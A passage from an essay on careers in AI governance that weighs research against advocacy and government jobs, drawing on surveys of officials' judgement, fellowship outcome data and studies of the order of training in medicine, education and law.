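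| If a is | Value of one more advocate, in researchers (202.5 researchers, 55.75 advocates) | The same, allowing for researchers' part-time advocacy (180 and 65) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 10.9 | 8.3 |

Given the staff counts, one more researcher and one more advocate are worth the same when a is about 0.22. If a is lower, the field should hire another researcher, even though it already has more than three researchers for every advocate.

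Under this formula, the best share of advocates in the field is equal to a. Segerie would like closer to one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three, which amounts to believing that a is between 0.5 and 0.75. Moving 73 researchers into advocacy would make the two groups equal in size. This would improve results by about 22 percent if a were 0.5, but worsen them by about 17 percent if a were 0.2.

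Nobody has measured *a*, and the available evidence is mixed. Green-Lowe's meetings suggest that it is fairly high, because simple explanations were new to the people who write laws. Segerie cites a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves and that the field therefore needs more of them, but one could also conclude that each advocate achieves rather little.

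The formula also ignores the fact that research accumulates. An advocate can still use a paper from 2022, but a meeting last year with a staffer who has since left is worth almost nothing. Green-Lowe listed eleven policy ideas that he thought nobody was taking to decision-makers. If that backlog is as good as he believes, counting researchers understates the supply of research, which strengthens his case. The formula also treats everyone in a group as equally able, though a bad advocate can put an office off a subject for years. Like the count, it leaves out government staff.

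### From a shortage to a first job

Even if Green-Lowe is right that the field badly needs advocates, it doesn't follow that a graduate should start as one, or that she should start in Congress. The advocates it needs are people who can persuade a committee chair, and a beginner can't do that in any job. She might learn how fastest by working for the chair, but she might also learn at a think tank that takes junior researchers to meetings, or by spending several years on a subject until staffers start calling her.

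Green-Lowe's own proposal is compatible with starting in research. He wants existing researchers to retrain as advocates, and he thinks it would be reasonable for them to spend six months learning the job. Segerie says that people with technical backgrounds often do very well in advocacy, particularly on a team with somebody who knows the institutions. If they are right, a few years of research do little to keep a person out of the work the field most needs.

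A shortage of ideas could also be a reason to spend some time in government first. If Ngo was right that good proposals are scarce, the field needs people who can write proposals that an agency could carry out. Clarke's interviewees said that experience in or near the institution is very helpful for this, though not strictly necessary.

Timing weakens the inference further. Green-Lowe's count dates from 2025, and a graduate who starts work in 2027 will probably need several years before she can fill a senior post of either kind. By then donors may have followed his advice, or a new law may have created an agency with hundreds of jobs. When choosing a first job, she would do better to ask which setting will teach her the skill she lacks and how much of the other skill she will lose there.

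## How researchers lose touch with practice and officials lose touch with analysis

A newcomer who goes into research gets plenty of practice at analysis and much less at working out what a government office can accept. One who goes into government usually gets the opposite. Advisers worry that the neglected skill fades, so that after some years the researcher writes papers nobody can use and the official believes claims that a careful reader would question. Researchers have measured officials' judgement fairly well, but it is much harder to say whether government work caused the faults they found.

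### Papers that nobody can act on

In the summer of 2024, Akash Wasil supervised research fellows on the ERA AI Fellowship in Cambridge, and he wrote up the advice he repeatedly gave them in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* (2024). He thinks one of the most common reasons research adds nothing is that it has no target audience. A fellow can spend several months writing 20 to 50 pages on an important topic and then find that nobody in a position to act has any use for them.

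Researchers can lose touch with practice because they write for one another. In a university, other academics decide who gets published and promoted, so a researcher learns to anticipate their objections. A paper that corrects last year's model of AI risk may impress the people who built the model but not help any official make a decision. Researchers outside universities can fall into the same habit, since their colleagues are usually the first to read their work and the quickest to praise it.

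Researchers also lose touch with practice when they choose a question that no institution could act on. Wasil gives the example of a fellow who tries to work out "what to do about open-source risks", the risks from AI models that anyone can download. No single office deals with all of those risks. But someone at California's Office of Emergency Services has to decide how to categorize AI incidents for its yearly report to the legislature, and a researcher could find out who that is and what they are unsure about.

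Timing can also make a good paper useless. Brundage says many AI policy papers don't help him for this reason, though he allows that they may help somebody else. Some come too early, when the ideas are still too abstract for any particular person to base a decision on. Others are specific enough but come too late to matter, and a month's delay can be enough.

Researchers can't easily tell in advance which papers are too early. CSET's work on chip controls became useful only years later. Its proposals named particular kinds of equipment and legal tools, so officials could use them when they were ready to act. A paper published at the same time that only urged governments to "consider controls on computing power" would have been much less useful.

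A researcher who is losing touch can probably name the papers she is responding to but not the people who would carry out her recommendations. She addresses those recommendations to "policymakers", learns about amendments from the news, and rarely gets a follow-up question from an official. These signs are normal in her first year but more worrying if they persist into her fifth.

Wasil's remedy is for fellows to name the individuals they want to influence and, if possible, talk to a few of them before settling on a project. He begins his own projects by sending an outline of one or two pages to about ten people, because a researcher can otherwise work for months before somebody points out a problem that would have changed the whole project. He also suggests writing memos, short explainers or draft legislation instead of long papers. Officials are unlikely to find a paper on their own, he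 warns, so the author has to plan how to get it to them.

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, went further in a reply to the post, saying it was "not crazy" to spend half of a research project talking to people. The researcher would first learn what constraints her audience faces, then use their reactions to improve her ideas, and finally try to get somebody to act on those ideas.

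In an eight-week summer project, this would leave a beginner only four weeks for reading, analysis and writing. Someone who already analyses policy well might gain a lot from the trade, but a newcomer who took the job to learn analysis would give up half of the practice. Wasil makes an exception for projects that build expertise, which he thinks are worth doing even if nobody else ever uses the result. He also defends work for future readers, because a policy window may last only a few weeks, which is too short to develop a good plan from nothing.

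Brundage suggests an easier remedy, which is to write some short, informal pieces alongside the formal ones. A comment on a recent paper or a summary of a conference takes little time to write, so it can appear while people are still interested, and the author learns sooner what readers think of it.

### What officials say about research

Complaints about useless research are much older than AI governance. In 1979 the social psychologist Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and officials live in two communities with different values, rewards and languages. If he was right, officials may ignore a sound and relevant study because its author was trying to satisfy other researchers. Long training in one community could also make it harder to work in the other.

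Some of the best evidence comes from asking officials what they find useful. Avey and Desch (2013), in *2011 Policymaker Survey*, contacted 915 people who had held senior American national security posts under the two Presidents Bush or President Clinton. The 234 who responded had spent an average of 24 years in government. They rated several ways of doing social science research:

| Type of research | Very useful | Not very useful, or not useful at all |
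|---|---|---|
| Area studies (research on a particular region) | 66% | 3% |
| Case studies of recent events | 60% | 3% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 6% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 30% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 45% |
| Formal models (mathematical accounts of behaviour) | 4% | 59% |

Asked for an example of research that doesn't help policymakers, one official named any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages. Another couldn't think of an example because they didn't have time to read much. A third thought outside analysis could never be relevant to carrying out a policy, since the problems come up "in the moment".

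Still, about 87 percent of them said scholars should act as informal advisers, and only 5 percent said scholars should stay out of policymaking. Among those who used arguments from social science in their work, 69 percent said they used them as intellectual background, while 13 percent said they applied them directly. Research may therefore influence officials in ways that researchers never hear about.

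Caplan's account fits only some of this. LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) quoted Avey and Desch's conclusion that the gap between researchers and officials was widest for the most senior officials and tended to be wider for more educated ones. It took this to mean that people who know more about a subject trust experts less. Avey and Desch gave a milder explanation: officials who know advanced techniques also know their limits. Either way, unfamiliar language can't be the whole problem. If it were, the officials with the most academic training should have found academic work the easiest to use.

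The two communities also overlap. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) covers 291 people who had held fairly senior American posts in security, trade or development. About 38 percent had also held a position at a university or college, and 29 percent at a think tank or private foundation. Only 8 percent of those contacted took part, and former academics may be unusually willing to answer academics' questions, so the true shares could be lower. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews, concludes that it may be misleading to treat the two communities as separate, since some officials value and use research much more than others.

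The American ratings may be a poor guide to AI policy. According to Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics*, Avey and Desch's respondents were overwhelmingly from the Defense Department and fairly senior, although junior staff are often the ones who use research. Setting a computing threshold for AI developers also requires more quantitative analysis than handling a crisis at an embassy.

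The ratings also mostly concern university research, but the newcomer may be choosing a think tank. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who has held part-time posts at think tanks, wrote in *The Ideas Industry* that he couldn't recall ever knowing more than his colleagues there about the details of how a policy was moving through government. Losing touch with practice is probably a smaller danger in a Washington think tank than in a university department, at least for staff who meet officials.

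Health researchers have studied the same problem for decades. In 2002, Simon Innvær and colleagues reviewed interviews with health policymakers and found that officials most often said personal contact and timely, relevant research helped them use evidence. This supports Wasil and Brundage, but it relies on officials' own accounts of what would help, and few would admit to ignoring a timely study from someone they knew.

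### How government work can dull analysis

Kissinger worried that people in office stop adding to what they know. They may also stop checking it. An aide with two hours to recommend a vote will seldom have time to check a statistic in a lobbyist's handout. In her first month she knows she is skipping a step, but by her third year she may no longer notice.

Officials also read little research. In Avey and Desch's survey, 64 percent called newspapers a very important source of information for their jobs, compared with 18 percent for academic books and articles. In 2022, Avey and colleagues asked officials for up to three main sources on international affairs, and 36 percent chose their professional network while 20 percent chose academic work.

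Relying on trusted contacts is sensible for someone with no time to read. Todd Moss works this way on nuclear power. But a contact list can be lopsided, and officials partly choose who is on it. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices ask stakeholders for their opinions as well as responding to constituents who write in. An office that always calls the same few companies about AI will hear much the same thing each time and may mistake that agreement for evidence.

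Loyalty adds to the problem. A congressional aide gets ahead by being competent and loyal to the member, and part of the job is to defend positions the member has already taken. If a senator has publicly backed licences for AI developers, the aide will spend far more time collecting arguments for licensing than against it. Lawyers do the same for clients without harm, but it becomes a fault when the aide can no longer say what she would have advised before the senator took a position.

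Colleagues of an official who has lost touch with analysis might notice that she sounds equally sure about everything, or that she never checks whether her predictions came true. She may be unable to name a fact that would change her mind about a bill. When she explains where a figure came from, she usually names someone who wanted something from her.

### Tests of officials' judgement

#### Overconfidence

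Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending one of four advanced military education programmes in North America and Europe. In most cohorts, over 90 percent of students took part, so the results don't come only from people who enjoy quizzes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

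When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 percent for 100 statements, of which 57 are true, scores 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. Saying 57 percent each time would have scored about 0.25. A person with no knowledge can score exactly 0.25 by answering 50 percent to every question.

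The officials' average score was 0.28, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

They also tended to overestimate the chances of whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others about the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110. If a lobbyist asks a staffer, "Could this bill drive AI companies out of the state?", the staffer may start with too high an estimate because of how the question was worded.

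Friedman gave the survey taken by one cohort of officials to 775 people recruited online, who were about as overconfident as the officials. This suggests that careers in national security hadn't corrected a common tendency toward overconfidence, not that they had caused it. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, were less overconfident. Events they called 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time. Friedman didn't compare the officials with policy researchers.

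The survey also measured quick impressions, while officials put more effort into real decisions, and some have colleagues who check their work. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. A government job built around careful analysis may well protect the skill better than a think tank job built around events.

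#### Misreading data

In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development, which then ran British aid. Each person read a small table of results and said which of two conclusions it supported. The researchers chose the numbers so that the obvious shortcut gave the wrong answer.

Here is an invented example of such a table. Suppose 300 districts raised their minimum wage, and poor people's incomes rose in 225 of them and fell in 75. Another 125 districts left the wage alone, and incomes rose in 105 and fell in 20. Incomes rose in 75 percent of the districts that raised the wage and 84 percent of those that didn't, but someone in a hurry sees that 225 is by far the biggest number and concludes that raising the wage helped.

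Some staff saw a table about a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers labelled as a study of the minimum wage. The right conclusion was chosen by 65 percent of those who saw the skin cream table but only 45 percent of those who saw the minimum wage version, which is less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Staff were more likely to misread the minimum wage table when it conflicted with their political views. Those who most strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than staff with neutral views to read it correctly when it showed a higher minimum wage making poor people worse off. Those who most strongly favoured unequal incomes were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed the opposite. Neither group's views affected how they read the skin cream table.

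Banuri and colleagues also asked staff which of two treatments health authorities should use against a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment would certainly save 4,000. The other had a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Only 22 percent chose the gamble when the question described the results as people saved, but 65 percent chose it when the question described the same results as deaths. College students had shown a similar pattern in the original experiment, published in 1981.

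This study also had no group of researchers, so the closest comparison is between staff with different degrees. Those who had studied economics or development read both tables more accurately, which somewhat supports learning analysis before entering government. But the minimum wage label lowered their accuracy about as much as everyone else's, so the training seems to have made them better at reading tables without making them less partisan. People who choose economics may also have been better with numbers to begin with.

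#### Misjudging voters

The third study, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018), examines how well congressional staff know their constituents' opinions, which people in politics should be good at judging. In August 2016 the researchers surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who usually advise members directly on how to vote. They asked these staffers what share of the people in their district or state would support each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates based on large opinion polls. The respondents were 101 staffers from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent.

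The guesses were poor. About 91 percent of the staffers underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, while nearly every Republican overestimated it. The local estimates of opinion are also imprecise, by about seven points either way on the carbon question, but 72 percent of the staffers who answered it missed by more than that.

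Staffers tended to assume that voters agreed with them. On each policy, the average guesses of voter support from staffers who favored it and staffers who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups were less accurate than those who relied more on unions and other liberal groups with large memberships. Most of the errors were in a conservative direction, so any contact that pushed a guess the other way would tend to make it more accurate, even if the liberal groups didn't supply better information.

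Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had no researchers in their sample, but they checked whether experience mattered. The staffers had worked in Congress for nine years on average, and those who had been there longest were neither better nor worse at judging their constituents' opinions. So there is no sign that the job either eroded or taught this skill, which counts against the claim that working in a legislature teaches people what the public will accept. Staff may still learn very well what their own boss will accept, which the survey didn't measure.

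Showing that government work damages judgement would require testing people as they enter government or research, and again several years later. None of the three studies did anything like this. They are good evidence that experienced officials make serious errors of judgement, and a graduate would be unwise to assume that a few years in government will teach her to avoid them. But they give her no reason to think that a few years at a think tank would teach her any better.

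### When a think tank wants a particular answer

Researchers can lose their analytical skill without leaving research. Drezner has described a boss who wanted a report to reach a predetermined conclusion. A research assistant in that position still reads studies and writes footnotes but, much like the senator's aide, practices defending an answer instead of finding one. The assistant may be less aware of this than the aide, who knows she is working for a politician.

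Officials notice work of this kind. When Avey and Desch asked officials for examples of unhelpful research, one described studies whose authors choose their conclusion first and then look for evidence to support it. Another named the Heritage Foundation as a frequent source of "agenda-driven" studies. These are two opinions from a long list, and the second official may simply have disliked Heritage's politics.

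Findings can be slanted even without a boss's instructions. Banuri and colleagues describe work by Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu, who used software to infer economists' political leanings from their earlier papers. Those leanings predicted the size of the effects the economists later reported on questions such as how people respond to taxes. If academics with secure jobs and expert reviewers are prone to this, junior staff whose jobs depend on the next grant at a think tank with a known position probably are too.

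Review and disclosure can fail as safeguards in either setting. Banuri and colleagues note that policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and at hiding doubtful assumptions in footnotes and appendices. People who write reports for funders could learn the same tricks. Before taking a research post, an applicant could ask for an example of a report whose conclusion changed during review, or one that annoyed the organisation's supporters. If nobody can think of one, a year there may improve her analytical skills less than she would expect from the job title.

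### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training against overconfidence has the best evidence. At the start of the survey, Friedman gave randomly selected officials about an extra page to read, which took around two minutes. It included an explanation and a graph showing that earlier groups had been far too sure of themselves. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all of the improvement came from being more cautious.

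That is a large improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still scored worse on average than someone who answered 50 percent to every question. Each person took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a week. Longer courses have also worked. Friedman reports that a one-hour online course improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, and that Megan Kelly and David Mandel used six videos to make intelligence analysts more accurate.

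The evidence that discussion helps is weaker. Banuri and colleagues gave their two problems to 81 British aid officials at a staff retreat, first alone in the morning and then in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12 percent, though seeing the table a second time may account for some of that. Discussion didn't help with the disease question, where people still preferred the gamble when they read about deaths. The researchers suspect that discussion helps when one partner can show the other the right answer, and the disease question has no right answer.

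Other remedies are reasonable but untested in these studies. Friedman advises officials to weigh several explanations at once. In 2002 American analysts focused on whether Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and gave too little weight to the correct explanation, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Banuri and colleagues suggest appointing someone to argue the opposite case before a major decision. Secondments might help both researchers and officials. Wasil's and Wildeford's advice about talking to the audience is reasonable too, but neither compares projects that followed it with projects that didn't.

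A newcomer can copy the tested part of this by writing down predictions with probabilities and checking them later. A legislative correspondent could estimate the chance that a bill will leave committee by June, or that an independent expert will agree with a company's claim about its costs. If she gives twenty predictions a 90 percent chance each, about eighteen should come true. If only twelve do, she is trusting somebody too much, and her notes may show whom.

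The same habit could help a researcher build political skill, although nobody has tested it for this. Before sending out a paper on incident reporting, she could write down which offices will reply, what each will object to and whether any part of the proposal will appear in a bill within a year. Junior staff at think tanks rarely hear that they have misjudged a committee chair, but she could find this out by checking her predictions against what happened.

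## What is known about outcomes and the order of training

A newcomer can check her predictions to see whether her judgement is improving, but she can't tell from them whether it would have improved faster in the other job. Nobody appears to have tested this by following people on both routes into AI governance. Several programmes that place people in policy jobs publish figures on where their alumni go, and researchers at Harvard have compared fellows in four American programmes with applicants who nearly got in. There is also evidence from medicine, law and school classrooms on whether people should practise before they study.

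### Where alumni go

Most of the published figures come from programmes that bring scientists and engineers into government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's latest call for applicants, which includes a figure for its alumni. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts the fellows who stayed on in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) gives the size of its fellowship in its *Program History*. In the Issues in Science and Technology podcast interview *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, Alexander, who directs the AAAS fellowship, estimated how many fellows stay in government. Alberts and four co-authors (2025) report the results of a similar scheme in California's state government, which Alberts helped start. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie,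 who argued that the field needs more advocates, gives a rough count of the alumni of ML4Good, an AI safety training programme he founded.

| Programme | Size | Where alumni went | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 100 fellows and alumni | Over 90% moved into full-time policy or government jobs | Horizon |
| TechCongress | 130 fellows placed by December 2025 | 35 became full-time congressional staff (27%) | TechCongress |
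| AAAS | 281 fellows in 2024–25; 4,645 alumni | About 40–50% stay in federal, regional or local government | Its fellowship director |
| California science fellows | 172 fellows in 15 years | 84% in policy-related careers, including 36% in state government | People involved in the scheme |
| ML4Good | About 400 alumni | About 150 work in the field (37.5%) | Its founder |

These percentages measure different things. Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government, so it includes both a fellow who goes to a think tank and stays there and one who moves to the State Department. TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress to get its 27 percent. It also reports that 67 percent of its alumni work in the public sector or "social impact", which is a much broader category.

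Outcomes also depend on when fellows are counted. USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 AAAS fellows at the American aid agency, which hired some of them as regular employees. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025, so a count of those fellows today would look worse for reasons unrelated to the fellowship.

Some figures are too vague to use. AAAS reports on its alumni website that 76 percent "continued to advocate for specific policy", but doesn't say how many people it asked or how many answered.

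The 90 percent figure combines all of Horizon's alumni, so a 23-year-old graduate can't use it to predict what would happen to her after a junior placement. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can only go to think tanks, and their placements last six months. More senior fellows get a year, with a possible second term.

None of the five programmes reports how many people went into government and later returned to research. Closer evidence comes from a Canadian programme that places researchers in health organisations. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* traced 87 of its alumni and found 32 in universities, 25 in the public sector and 15 in research on how to deliver health care. Half of those in universities were assistant or associate professors. Time in a practical setting evidently didn't prevent these people from working in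 research afterwards, but they were already researchers when they joined. Someone who has only worked for a congressman would probably find it harder to move into research.

UKRI, Britain's public research funder, runs a scheme that lends academics to policy organisations. UKRI (2024) describes the first cohort of 24 fellows in ten host organisations as very successful. The evaluators interviewed 18 of the fellows, all of whom had enjoyed the experience and felt they had learned a lot about how research and policy connect. The evaluation was early and covered people who already had research careers, so it can't show where a British graduate should start.

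The evidence on research programmes is thinner. 80,000 Hours lists places where people who took BlueDot's AI governance course now work, including RAND and CSET, but doesn't say how many people took the course. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent said they were working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alumni with good news may have been more likely to reply. If none of the others worked on alignment, the share among all alumni of those cohorts would be about 36 percent. Most of these alumni did technical research, so the survey provides little evidence about careers in governance.

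### Why a high placement rate can show very little

Suppose a fellowship takes 20 people, and three years later 18 of them work in policy. It can truthfully advertise a 90 percent success rate. But because it picked keen, well-qualified people, perhaps 17 of the 20 would have found policy jobs without it. In that case the fellowship raised the share working in policy by five percentage points, or one person in 20.

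A second fellowship takes 20 people who have few other ways into policy, and ten of them end up working in it. If three of the ten would have done so without the fellowship, it changed seven careers, an effect of 35 percentage points, even though its 50 percent placement rate looks much worse than the first fellowship's.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants doesn't solve this problem if the selectors are at all good at identifying people likely to succeed. Suppose half of the applicants rejected by the first fellowship found policy jobs anyway. The fellows' rate was 40 points higher, but the fellowship still accounts for only five of those points. The other 35 come from selecting people who were already more likely to find policy jobs.

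ML4Good's figure has the same problem, because its 150 alumni in the field had chosen to apply for a course on AI safety and many were probably already heading into the field. Nobody knows how many would have entered it without the course, and Segerie tells readers to discount the figure because the programme is his. Some of the 150 now have policy jobs at the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute, but others are at MATS, another training programme. Someone who takes three courses before getting a job can therefore be counted as a success three times.

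TechCongress is harder to judge because people who win such a competitive fellowship tend to have other options. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, its founder, Moore (2021), reported 865 applicants in a year. According to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, the 2026 cohort had 15 fellows. If the number of applicants is still about the same, the fellowship accepts roughly one in 58.

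But those options may not include Congress. Moore estimated that fewer than 20 of its nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology, and he told the committee that he got his first internship because his father had worked in the Senate. An engineer without that connection might never have found a way in. TechCongress could therefore resemble the second fellowship more than the first, though Moore was asking Congress to support fellowships and had a strong incentive to describe the situation this way.

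Changing how a programme selects people can also change its success rate. California's fellowship at first judged applicants almost entirely on their scientific achievements, in interviews that resembled oral exams. It now scores them on leadership potential, communication and collaboration, commitment to the mission, ability to benefit from the fellowship and scientific skill, in that order. Picking people for their commitment to public service should raise the share who stay in policy, even if the fellowship teaches them nothing new.

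In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, Founders Pledge found that every fellow who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service. The fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter that work, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on their careers.

### Fellows compared with people who nearly got in

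Unlike the programmes' own figures, *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) tracks both fellows and finalists who didn't get an offer or a placement. It covers 2,141 people who applied to one of four American fellowships: the Presidential Management Fellows Program, Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. It traces their jobs through a database of public professional profiles, from ten years before they applied to as many as nine years after.

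They then compared how much government employment rose in each group. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of each group worked in government beforehand, and that 75 percent of the fellows and 45 percent of the finalists did afterwards. The fellows' share rose by 55 percentage points and the finalists' by 25, so the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points. This method removes any lasting difference between the groups that was already visible before they applied.

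The real estimate was also 30 points in the year after the fellowship. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship. This large effect shows that some fellowships do more than select people who would have succeeded anyway.

Even so, 57 percent of the finalists who missed out worked in government at some point afterwards. A programme that claimed credit for every alumnus in a government job would be taking credit for many people who could have got there without it. (The 57 percent covers any government job over several years, while the 30 points refer to a single year, so one can't be subtracted from the other.)

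The 30-point estimate could be too high. Finalists in the Presidential Management Fellows Program still had to find an agency that would take them, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Government Capacity* notes that only about half typically did so in recent years. Some of the others may have stopped looking because they had a better offer elsewhere or had lost interest in government work. Their earlier job histories wouldn't reveal a recent change of mind, so the method would wrongly attribute its effect to missing the fellowship.

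It is also unclear why the fellowships kept people in government. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the obstacle for young people seems to be access, because applying for government jobs is slow and confusing, while a fellowship lets them apply once and often matches them with a post. Agencies can sometimes hire fellows directly when the fellowship ends. If access is the explanation, the fellows stayed because they were already in government. Linos and colleagues didn't measure skill, so the fellows may not have become any better at the work than the finalists would have been.

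Finalists were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia afterwards, and the difference persisted. This is the most useful result for someone who plans to alternate between research and policy, because it suggests that a first placement in government keeps some people out of universities for years. Many of them may have been glad of it, but a graduate who plans to work in Congress briefly before starting a research career may not follow that plan.

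Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for the research fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or for Talos, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe. A first placement in research could be just as hard to leave.

### Scientists who arrive in a legislature

The California scheme offers some direct evidence on the order of training, because its fellows have PhDs or similar degrees and have trained mostly in research. Legislative offices in Sacramento seem to use the fellows' analytical skills as soon as they arrive. In a survey of 67 former fellows, 89 percent said their office had changed course after they corrected a misreading of technical information, and 56 percent said this happened every week or month. These are the fellows' own accounts, and people tend to remember the times when others took their advice.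 But Sam Blakeslee, a state senator who hosted fellows, also said the fellows could tell when lobbyists were misusing poor science.

Some early fellows lacked the ability to work fast with little information, cover subjects outside their field and take direction from staff who disagreed with them. In response, the organisers changed whom they selected and started the year with a month of training on how bills move and how to explain science to legislators. Alberts and his co-authors think a month can provide a foundation but not real political acumen.

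This gives mild support to starting with research, since the scientists' training was useful from the start and most of them have stayed in policy-related work. However, there is no comparison with people who went straight into the legislature from college. The scheme's selectors also chose scientists they thought would adapt, and a doctorate takes far longer than the two or three years at a think tank that most advisers have in mind.

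### Training order in medicine, classrooms and law

Medical schools traditionally taught science for a couple of years before students spent much time with patients. Many now introduce patients earlier. In 2006 Tim Dornan and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of this early experience, published between 1992 and 2001. They found that it motivated students, made them more confident with patients, helped them learn to communicate and made the science seem more relevant.

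The evidence behind these findings is rather weak. Of the 116 results that the reviewers considered strong and important enough to use, about three-quarters came from descriptive studies, which had no comparison group. The studies varied so much that the review doesn't combine their results into one effect size. Many of the benefits were increases in confidence and satisfaction, which can rise without any improvement in skill.

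The medical evidence supports spending a summer in a legislature during a degree better than it supports spending three years there before any research training. A hospital ward resembles a congressional office in some ways, since both are busy and hierarchical, and beginners in both watch people make decisions under pressure. But medical students visit wards as part of a course, with teachers who are supposed to explain what they have seen, and then return to lectures. A staff assistant who spends a year answering phones does so outside any course of study.

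Education researchers have tested the order of practice and instruction much more rigorously. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies, with 166 comparisons, of two ways to teach a new idea. One group of students tried to solve a problem before having a lesson on the method. The other group had the lesson first and then worked on problems. In one of Kapur's experiments, for example, pupils tried to invent a way to measure how consistently footballers scored before a teacher explained the standard deviation.

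Students who tried the problem first did better by 0.36 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). That would put the average student in this group ahead of about 64 percent of those who had the lesson first. The benefit was larger when teachers closely followed Kapur's recommended method. Correcting for publication bias raised the estimate to 0.87, but such corrections usually make an effect smaller, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. Kapur also developed productive failure, the theory that the review supports.

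The studies mostly concerned specific ideas in mathematics and science, and the whole sequence often took a few lessons, so they don't show that newcomers should struggle in a government office first and learn analysis afterwards. For general skills that apply across subjects, results were better when instruction came first. Breaking down a policy question is closer to a general skill than to a single concept such as the standard deviation, so this part of the review points towards starting with research.

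The lesson after the struggle also matters, because in it a teacher shows students why their attempts fell short. An aide whose amendment fails may never learn whether the idea was bad, the timing was wrong or the committee chair disliked her boss. The nearest equivalent in a policy career is probably to work for a year or two and then take a master's with a teacher who can help make sense of what happened. Many advisers already recommend this order for other reasons.

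Lawyers' training resembles policy work more closely than either of these, because lawyers also have to interpret rules and apply them to messy facts. For *Educating Lawyers* (Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, 2007), William Sullivan and his co-authors visited 16 law schools in the United States and Canada. They were impressed by how quickly first-year students learned to reason like lawyers. Teachers questioned students about one court decision after another until the students could pick out the legally relevant facts.

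They also thought the schools paid too little attention to dealing with clients and to professional ethics. They recommended teaching analysis, practice and ethics together from the start, because practical courses added at the end would not change habits formed in the first year. Newcomers who start in a research job could find the habit of writing for other researchers just as hard to break.

But *Educating Lawyers* is based on visits and interviews. It reports no effect sizes, and Sullivan and his co-authors didn't test whether graduates of schools that combined the three became better lawyers. Its conclusions are the considered opinions of experienced observers, and they provide about as much evidence as the better career advice in AI governance.

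Together, the medical and legal evidence favours mixing study and practice early over finishing one before starting the other, which lends some support to jobs that combine research and policy work. But none of this evidence compares anything like three years at a think tank with three years in Congress.

### A study that could settle more of it

Researchers could learn a lot by comparing applicants who just got into a fellowship with those who just missed. AAAS already ranks its applicants in a way that would allow this. According to USAID's description of the process from 2018 to 2022, three former fellows scored each application, and at least four committee members then rated about three candidates per place. Committees interviewed about two candidates per place, then scored and ranked them. The last applicant accepted and the first rejected probably differ very little, since a slightly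 higher score from one interviewer could have reversed their order.

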